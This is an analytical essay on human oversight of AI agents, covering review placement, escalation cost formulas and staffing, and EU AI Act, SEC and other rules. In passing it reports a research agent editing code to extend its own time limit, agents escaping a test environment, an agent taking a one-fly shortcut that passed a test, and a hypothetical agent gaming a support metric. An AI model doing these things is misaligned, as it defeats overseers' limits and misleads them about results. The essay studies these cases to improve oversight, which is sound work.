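Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to use data from filmed fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method was to calculate the averages for each fly and then average those across the group.

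The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range that the test accepted. The team found only after reviewing the agent's steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was right. With another set of flies, the same procedure could have given a badly wrong answer.

The team examines outputs and logs after each run rather than watching the agents live. This was early enough here because nobody had used the result yet. The setting also favours oversight, because these scientists know the method and the purpose of their project is to find agents' mistakes. A laboratory that used an agent to save time might have accepted the file. Passi and Singh's vignettes describe in detail what it took to find one such error, but they can't show how common these errors are.

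They conclude that effective oversight needs four things: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Current products, they argue, tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect knowledge and observation. Their conditions also fit Knight Capital well:

| Condition | What the person needs | What was missing at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic understanding of what the system can do and how it fails | Nobody realised that one server still had the old code |
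| Observation | A clear enough view of the system's actions to interpret them | The dashboard lagged, showed no limits and didn't reveal the source of the positions |
| Control | Ways to limit or direct what the system does | No limit was connected to the router, and engineers had no procedure for halting it |
| Timely intervention | The ability to act before errors build up | Orders continued for 45 minutes, and one attempted repair spread the fault |

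If an employee works without these conditions, the firm has someone to blame but little control. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others made likely. Manheim and Homewood similarly describe systems in which a person is present to tick a box, but nobody designed the system to take that person's judgement into account.

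Better displays help people catch only some errors. In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. He can see at a glance if they don't, which means something has gone wrong early in the analysis. But one of the two programming languages involved counts from zero and the other from one, so an agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. Ryo knew to look for the shift because he understood the tools, so catching this error also depended on the knowledge condition.

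### Errors of purpose that no rule foresaw

The strongest case for keeping people involved is that they know what a task is for. The laboratory had no rule against using one fly to represent the group, because nobody had expected an agent to do that. A scientist who read the steps saw at once that the comparison no longer measured what it was supposed to.

Passi and Singh also mention an agent that Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When some ran too long, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Once people recognised that this defeated the purpose of the limit, they no longer needed a person to watch for it, because they could put the limit somewhere the agent couldn't edit. A rule that counts the flies in the analysis would now be just as easy to write.

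People seem to engage when a question is about purpose. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, but they clearly don't approve plans by reflex.

Users also know what they have consented to, which a judge can misread. Only the user can answer a question like "Do you want me to overwrite the project's history?", but when the agent shows a long command and asks whether to run it, a judge may well be better at recognising the danger. These questions need different reviewers, even though both can appear in the same kind of approval prompt.

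This also limits what the comparisons with cars and insulin can show. Doctors agree on a target range for glucose, and a sensor measures glucose continuously. A car can measure its distance from the vehicle in front and how fast the gap is closing. In the insulin trial, the machine controlled the same quantity the researchers used to judge success. Some limits on agents are like this, such as a cap of EUR 5,000 or a ban on deleting a database, and the case for acting on them automatically is strong.

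Many agent tasks have no such measure. Suppose a firm asks an agent to improve customer support, and an automatic controller tracks the average time to close a request. The agent could lower that average by closing difficult requests without solving them, and the controller would record an improvement. A faster controller would only move the agent towards the wrong target sooner, but a person who read ten of those requests would soon find the problem.

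The deadlines also differ. A driver may have a second or two to brake, whereas someone reviewing a draft contract can usually wait until tomorrow. The comparisons are therefore most relevant to agents that act quickly and continuously, and least to those that produce a few important documents.

But a person who knows the purpose of a task may still not notice when an agent's work fails to serve it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was visible in the text, and the shortcut with the single fly was much harder to find. Most of the evidence that people catch errors of purpose comes from cases in which somebody caught one. Nobody seems to have planted such errors in agents' work and compared how many people and judges catch. Until somebody runs that test, a firm that relies on a reviewer to catch these errors should at least give that reviewer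 time to read the work and authority to reject it.

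## At which point in the loop should people decide?

People can only check a small share of an agent's actions carefully, so a firm has to choose when to involve them. They can approve consequential actions one by one, watch the agent and interrupt it, set limits before it starts, or review its work afterwards and revise the rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that these options differ in information, delay and workload. Someone who approves a plan to pay this month's invoices can't catch a wrong account number that the agent fills in later, but a person shown every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

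| Placement | What people can prevent | What it demands of them | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each consequential action | Any harm they recognise in the request, even if irreversible | An informed decision each time, while the agent waits | They approve out of habit, or the harmful action never reaches them |
| Watching, with power to interrupt | Harm that builds up over several steps | Sustained attention and a fast response | The harm happens before they react |
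| Setting limits beforehand | Every action outside the limits, if the agent can't bypass them | Foresight about which harms to rule out | The limits have a gap, or the agent does harm within them |
| Reviewing afterwards and revising the rules | Repeats of a failure, and lasting harm if they can still undo it | Time, good records and knowledge of the task | The first harm is irreversible, or nobody changes the rules |

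### A decision for every action

A contributor to Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion platform, argues in *Article 14 at runtime* that firms should be able to show evidence of oversight for each action an agent takes. In the post's example, an agent has permission to read, export and delete data, and its calls may each pass a safety test but together amount to data theft. The author therefore wants the system to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and to record the reason.

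In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He warns that constant escalation would treat every agent as a suspect, and notes that nobody regulates banks by reviewing each employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara replies that banks do use computers to score every transaction, then pass a small fraction to people. He adds that without a record of actions, outsiders have only the firm's word that the permissions were justified.

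Sirkkavaara's reply answers the worry about overreach, because every action can require a decision without requiring a person to make it. But Wehrung's first point still stands. An agent that can't delete data can't complete the sequence, whether or not a check would have recognised it.

### Limits before the agent starts

Passi and Singh want more of this work to happen before execution. They call this early work steering, and divide it into configuration, such as restricting folders or setting a spending budget, and guidance, such as working with the agent to revise its plan. They also want builders and deployers to share the responsibility. Users can't inspect steps that the product doesn't show, and can't act on a problem unless their employer gives them the time and authority.

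Steering an agent also takes effort. The biologists in the study debated how much of the scientific method to write into an agent's instructions. The agent had to guess the method if they wrote too little, but writing too much meant doing the work they wanted to delegate. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with short ones, but the detailed ones cost more to run.

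*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) compares such limits to the way institutions delegate authority by approving rules rather than every individual action. Its "delegation envelope" is the set of actions an agent may take alone. The agent must ask at the edge of the envelope and escalate or refrain outside it. The more severe an action's possible consequences, the more certain the system must be that it lies inside the envelope.

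Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* offers a more optimistic version of this view. Its author tried approving Claude Code's commands one at a time, but often didn't understand what they were for and soon gave blanket permission for many of them. He prefers the methods that organisations already use to supervise employees, such as least privilege, which means giving each worker access only to what the job requires. This is hard to apply strictly to an employee with many duties, but a firm can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox containing only the files for that task.

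The other method separates proposing, reviewing and executing. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes two years, a month of review adds little to the total time. The essay makes this argument in response to a 2024 warning from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force companies to cut back on human checks.

Commenters on Understanding AI reply that these methods fail for far more capable systems, which could break out of their sandboxes or produce such reliably good plans that people stop questioning them. Another commenter points out that a bodyguard can't wait for a review. The author concedes that armies will probably automate some split-second decisions, but expects commanders to keep the strategic ones. He thinks the underlying dispute is about how far intelligence alone can overcome obstacles.

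The objection about sandboxes now applies to existing systems, since OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026. Limits are still worth having, but the escape is a reason to test them and watch for breaches. The objection about persuasion also applies to present systems, because a reviewer who has approved 500 good plans has little reason to read the next one closely, even if the agent isn't deceptive. The factory argument is much weaker for bank transfers, which take seconds to execute.

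### Watching in proportion to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen want firms to match monitoring to the risk of each deployment. They say engineering budgets currently drive the choice, and compare this to a hospital that decides which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They would apply much heavier monitoring to an agent that checks loan applications than to one that summarises meetings.

Their best argument is about the people who review the alerts. They report that 71 per cent of staff in cybersecurity operations centres experience burnout, and that many of the alerts there are false. Reviewing an agent's work can also take specialist knowledge, for example to tell a defensible compliance decision from a discriminatory one. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

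A deployment's purpose is an unreliable guide to its risk. A meeting summariser that can send emails could leak a confidential discussion, so an agent's risk tier should depend on what it can do as well as what the firm wants it to do.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. In their view, the risks to people grow as users give up control, partly because steps that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks.

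They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the error. The example supports keeping people in charge, but it equally supports giving them independent evidence, because those people had a second system to consult.

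Supporters of full autonomy hope it will compensate for human error, help researchers understand human intelligence, or lead to systems that solve global problems. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that even a system with general intelligence should remain under some human control.

How much their proposal would rule out depends on the definition. Their table of autonomy levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code in the top category, which would include ordinary coding agents. If what matters most is whether an agent can act "beyond predefined constraints", a coding agent in a secure sandbox is acceptable, and their position is close to the Understanding AI essay's. The main difference is that the essay relies on organisations to keep the constraints, while Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to avoid building agents without them.

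Keeping some human control may not be enough if people get worse at exercising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which extends Bainbridge's point about lost skills to people who supervise agents. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they haven't measured. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

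They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone is expected to authorise. Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, rotating reviewers between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

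Most of these positions are compatible because they concern different points in the loop. A firm could restrict an agent's permissions, have software score every action it can still take, and send a few of those actions to rested reviewers. The disagreements are about how long limits will hold as agents improve and how much people can contribute as reviewers, which depends partly on their workload.

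### Staffing for 209 flags a day

Suppose a firm's agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day, people then have to review 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones. At 5 minutes per flag, this takes over 17 hours, or three employees' time if each can do six hours of careful review a day. About one flag in 23 is correct, and the judge misses one harmful action a day.

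Suppose that 1,000 of the actions are irreversible, including 4 of the 10 harmful ones, and that the judge is equally accurate on these. If people review only flagged irreversible actions, they see about 14 flags, of which an average of 3.6 are on harmful actions.

| What people review before it takes effect | Items a day | Time at 5 minutes each | Harmful actions they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 20,000 | 1,667 hours | 10 |
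| Every flagged action | 209 | 17.4 hours | 9 |
| Flagged irreversible actions | 14 | 1.1 hours | 3.6 |

The narrower rule cuts the workload by about 94 per cent, and one in four escalated flags now marks a harmful action, which may help reviewers stay alert. But nobody sees the reversible harmful actions that the judge flags, an average of 5.4 a day, before they take effect. The firm could have the judge block these automatically, but the judge would also block about 190 harmless actions a day. Having people check all the reversible flags later would still take over 16 hours. Narrowing escalation therefore saves labour only if the firm finds a faster way to review the reversible flags or leaves some of them unreviewed.

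The firm could also use some of the saved time to make the judge stricter about irreversible actions. Suppose a lower threshold catches 97.5 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. People would spend 8.6 hours a day reviewing 104 flags. In the extra 7.5 hours, they would see another 0.3 harmful actions, or one for every 25 hours of work. At EUR 36 an hour, finding each one would cost EUR 900, which is worth paying to stop a wrongful transfer of EUR 7,200 but not one of EUR 200.

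All this assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they catch only half, reviewing every flag stops 4.5 harmful actions a day, and the narrow rule stops 1.8.

Making fewer actions irreversible reduces the review load without giving up as much. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where possible. If the firm made half of the irreversible actions reversible, people would review about 7 flags before the agent acts instead of 14. Somebody would still have to notice a mistaken deletion before the recycle bin was emptied.

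### Who classifies the risk?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its budget. In the staffing example, this rule would send all 1,000 irreversible actions to people, creating 83 hours of work a day.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, weigh the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and c_l the cost of the person's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, so asking is cheaper when

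p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Five minutes of a person's time at EUR 36 an hour costs EUR 3. If a mistake would cost EUR 12, the agent should ask when it is less than 75 per cent sure. For a payment of EUR 7,200 that the firm can't recover, the agent should ask when it is less than 99.96 per cent sure. The formula combines stakes and uncertainty, and reversibility matters because it lowers the cost of a mistake.

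The rule assumes that the person always decides correctly. If people catch only a share h of the agent's mistakes but never reject a correct decision, the threshold becomes 1 − c_l/(h × c_w). Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. With h = 0.136, it is never worth asking about the EUR 12 mistake, but it is still worth asking about the payment when the agent is less than 99.7 per cent sure. If reviewers are inattentive, the agent should therefore ask them fewer questions about small matters, but it may still be worth asking them about large ones.

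Someone or something also has to estimate p and the costs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three triggers for a review: a checkpoint in the application's specification, a request from the agent, or a decision by the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents. A specification is easy to inspect but covers only what its author foresaw. The agent may have more information about the particular step, but its estimate of its own reliability can be wrong.

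DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was, then asked whether it would act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy was above about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to escalate until it reached about 91 per cent. Without a stated accuracy, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and condition.

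GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent when it was told the penalty for a mistake and allowed to reason more. A small model trained to do the calculation made almost no errors when it was given the accuracy figure, but was right only about 84 per cent of the time without it. An agent deciding whether to pay an invoice rarely has such a figure.

It therefore makes sense for the deployer to classify actions by what each tool can do, and to treat any unlisted action as high-risk. The agent or a judge could raise an action's risk level but never lower it. This will produce some unnecessary questions, but an overconfident agent won't be able to exempt its own actions from review.

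*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the best rule doesn't simply refer the cases where the model is least certain to a person. A person may be no better than the agent at predicting whether a new customer will pay next year. But if the firm has two suppliers with similar names, the user can say which one was meant. A short question may then be enough for the agent to continue, where a full review would add nothing.

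Escalation by uncertainty also misses harmful actions that the judge rates as safe with high confidence. In the staffing example, about 19,800 actions a day go unflagged, and one of them is harmful. If people checked 20 of these at random each day, they would find a harmful one about once in 1,000 days. They are more likely to learn of one from a supplier's complaint, so the firm also needs reviews afterwards.

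### When nobody answers

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation suspends the agent until the approver responds. This is safe for a payment that can wait until Monday. But if reviewers work eight hours a day and the agents run around the clock, about two thirds of the 209 flags will arrive outside working hours, and reviewers will start each morning with 139 requests, or almost 12 hours of work. Under the narrower rule, they would start with about nine, which would take 45 minutes.

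Waiting can also be harmful. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and awaits instructions when something goes wrong. This works only if somebody is there to notice, and there may be nobody when the car makes deliveries without a passenger. A firm has to recheck whether someone will be there when it changes how it uses an agent, for instance by letting an office assistant run overnight.

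For ordinary absences, the firm can set a deadline after which a request goes to a second approver. For emergencies, it can authorise a limited response in advance, such as letting a security agent disconnect one infected computer but not the whole network. Silence should never count as approval of an irreversible action, because an attacker could then get a payment through by flooding the reviewers with requests. Telling reviewers after the payment has gone out, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control", is no substitute for their approval.

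### Harm in small steps

A rule applied to each action separately can miss a harmful series. Suppose an agent makes 200 edits to a price list, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake that costs EUR 500. The expected loss is EUR 0.50 per edit, so no single edit justifies a EUR 3 review, but the expected loss across all 200 edits is EUR 100.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend batch review for related actions, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. A 30-minute human review of the price list costs EUR 18 and pays for itself if it prevents at least 18 per cent of the expected loss. The agent has to hold back the new prices until the review is finished, or customers may already have placed orders.

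Whether an action is reversible can also change during a run. An agent that deletes both a database and its backup has destroyed the data through two actions that a fixed list might class as low-risk, because each deletion alone leaves a copy. The gate therefore needs to check that the other copy still exists before it allows either deletion. Limits on totals, such as deletions or exported records per day, offer some protection against sequences that nobody has foreseen. An agent could still do harm within those limits, and the firm may discover the pattern and write a rule against it only after a later review.

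### Moral crumple zones

Suppose the firm makes one employee responsible for all 209 flags but gives her only two hours a day to review them, which leaves 34 seconds for each. When a harmful payment goes out, the log shows that she approved it, and her manager blames her for not reading the request properly.

She is in Elish's moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Passi and Singh see the same danger in how companies present agents to the public. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could approve important actions and interrupt the agent. But users who don't understand what the agent is doing can't make much use of either power.

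Passi and Singh recommend that deployers specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, require it to repeat a task or contest its output. They also want firms to treat oversight as part of the job, with its own time, training and staff. Firms should, they add, secure access to the vendor's records before anything goes wrong. If the approval prompt hid the payee's account number, the employee needs those records to show that she couldn't have spotted the fraud.

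When builders and deployers share responsibility, each can blame the other. Dividing responsibility by decision would help. The builder should answer for what the approval prompt shows, the manager for staffing and permissions, and the approver for approving requests that she had the time, information and authority to refuse. An approver who has five minutes for each flag but approves a payment without reading the request is responsible for that mistake.

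## Do laws ask for watching or for stopping?

Some laws prescribe where people must decide. The European Union's AI Act requires records, monitoring and people who can intervene, but only for certain systems. A US rule for stockbrokers goes further and requires automatic controls that block orders. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST and from Singapore covers many more agents, but it is voluntary.

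### Four articles of the AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The articles most relevant to supervision are Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers and Article 72 on monitoring after sale.

| Article | Recording | Watching | Human intervention | Automatic prevention |
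|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (provider) | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | | | |
| 14 (mainly provider) | | People can monitor the system and interpret its output | People can override, reverse or interrupt it | |
| 26 (deployer) | Keep the logs for at least six months | Monitor the system in use | Assign competent people, and suspend use if there is a risk | |
| 72 (provider) | Collect data on performance | Analyse whether the system still complies | | |

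The last column is empty because none of the four articles requires software to block an action by itself.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Those logs have to include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention tool calls, but it probably requires more than a list of tool names. If an agent rejects job applicants by email, a log that omitted the recipients would hardly help anyone identify a risk.

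Article 26 requires an organisation that deploys a system to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, but only once it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The organisation must also give its overseers "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time, but an employer that allowed 34 seconds for each flagged action would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

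Article 72 sets up a slow feedback process in which providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring.

Article 9 could still create a duty to install a gate indirectly, though it doesn't prescribe any particular mechanism. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A provider may therefore find it hard to justify leaving out a short, exact rule that would prevent a serious harm.

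### Which agents, and from when?

These four articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is certain products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would normally fit neither group, however much money it moves, but one that ranks job applicants would be in the first.

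According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, and human involvement doesn't remove that status. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write the rejections.

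The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product law, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, so there seems to have been no further delay.

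Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It has little effect yet, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers have to monitor their systems against. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

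Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Providers often update their agents, and an agent could lose its exemption if a new model or an additional tool counts as a significant change. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether it does, and no court or regulator appears to have done so either.

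### Could a dashboard with a stop button satisfy Article 14?

Suppose an agent screens job applications and emails a rejection every 10 seconds. An employee watches a dashboard and can halt the agent with a button, but needs five minutes to notice a fault and react. By then, the agent has sent 30 more rejections.

There are good arguments from the wording of Article 14 that this set-up complies. The article requires that people can monitor the system and interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure", but it doesn't say that a person has to approve each action. It explicitly requires prior confirmation for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. That rule would add little if Article 14 already required prior approval for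 every system. The article also requires its measures only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The arguments against relying on a stop button alone start with the first paragraph, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks, and the third requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and level of autonomy. A button that works only after the harm is irreversible does little to prevent it. People must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", but a stop button halts all the work without reversing any of it.

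The button also has to halt the system "in a safe state". If it only kills the program, an applicant may be left marked as rejected although nobody has told her. The provider therefore has to design what happens after the halt, such as holding unsent emails and listing unfinished cases for staff.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A warning on the dashboard might satisfy that requirement. It is less clear whether the oversight would still be effective if reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands.

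A dashboard with a well-designed stop button could probably be enough for an agent whose mistakes people can detect and reverse in time. The recruitment agent might qualify if staff can reopen applications before anyone fills the job. The button alone seems unlikely to make oversight effective for actions that take effect at once and can't be undone. Even then, the wording doesn't clearly require evidence of oversight for every action, which the Futurium contributor wants. The provider could instead remove the tool, cap its use or hold only the irreversible actions for approval.

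A gate without human oversight wouldn't satisfy Article 14 either. Even if it blocked every prohibited email, people would still need to be able to understand, override and interrupt the agent.

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a dashboard with a stop button is enough for an agent. Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so they haven't been able to enforce it.

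### The missing standard on oversight

A harmonised standard could make "effectively" more precise. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the first harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management under Article 17. Following it therefore creates no such presumption for human oversight.

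A standard on oversight exists only as a draft. The edition from Germany's standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comments until 7 October 2026. DIN says it contains terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. A companion draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, reached the comment stage in May 2026. Neither draft is harmonised.

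For agents, a useful standard would require providers to measure how long a halt takes and how many planted violations the overseers catch. Otherwise, a provider could comply by documenting a stop button even if nobody would press it in time. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which could address the same problem sooner.

### Automatic limits for brokers

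The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. These brokers must have automatic controls that work before an order reaches the market. The controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others.

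The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. A dashboard that only showed the breach after the trade wouldn't comply. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which had a $2 million limit on an account but hadn't connected it to its order router.

The law can require this because an order already consists of numbers. Software can multiply price by quantity and compare the result with a limit, as it would for a daily cap on an agent's transfers. Every order also has to pass through the broker on its way to the exchange, so the checks can cover all of them. With limited exceptions, the rule requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. A mistaken rejection does some harm, but the trader can usually correct the order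 or ask for a higher limit.

The SEC leaves brokers to set "appropriate" thresholds, a judgement people make before trading starts. An absurdly high limit would breach the rule even if the system automatically blocked every order above it. Brokers must also send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and review the controls at least once a year, so the rule requires watching as well as stopping.

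EU law takes a similar approach to algorithmic trading. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of new orders, as well as a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. The difference between Article 14 and the market access rule therefore seems to come more from the subject each regulates than from a European preference for human oversight.

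No comparable number shows whether an agent has rejected a job applicant unfairly, but the agent's rejections can be counted. A law could require the deployer to set a maximum number of rejections the agent may send before somebody checks a sample, and to enforce it automatically. The SEC similarly makes firms set their own limits and connect them to the system. Article 14 permits a limit on rejections but doesn't expressly require one.

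### Prevention without a number

The Omnibus also requires prevention where no numerical limit exists. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to selling general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

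The preamble lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the safeguards providers can choose from, alongside refusal training, content filters and ways to detect abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

A filter for such images has to judge what they depict, so it will make mistakes. The law allows for this by requiring a reliable and reasonable safeguard without specifying an acceptable miss rate. That makes compliance harder to check than compliance with a credit limit, and regulators and providers may disagree about how many failures are too many. The law still requires prevention, and this duty applies a year before the first duties on human oversight.

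Elsewhere, the Omnibus names agents in a list of codes that describe which kinds of AI system an assessment body is competent to examine, but the list doesn't require agents to have a guardrail.

### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and Singapore

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary, although a contract could make it binding between two firms. It recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in production and define how people oversee them. It also recommends mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and clear responsibility for using them. It does not specify whether a person or a program triggers these mechanisms. It also recommends that safety metrics reflect response times to failures, which comes closer to measuring control lag than anything in Article 14.

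NIST took two preparatory steps on agents in early 2026, neither of which requires firms to install a gate or a dashboard. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor their access. In February, it launched an initiative to develop standards for agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that firms restrict an agent's tools and data before it starts, and require human approval before significant actions, such as payments or permanent deletions. It also recommends that firms monitor agents after deployment and check whether human oversight works, because reviewers may come to trust an agent too much.

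The framework covers all four kinds of duty and would apply to the invoice agent that the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out. But it is voluntary, so a firm in Singapore that lets its agent make payments without approval doesn't breach a legal duty under the framework. The firm is still responsible under ordinary law for the harm its agent causes.
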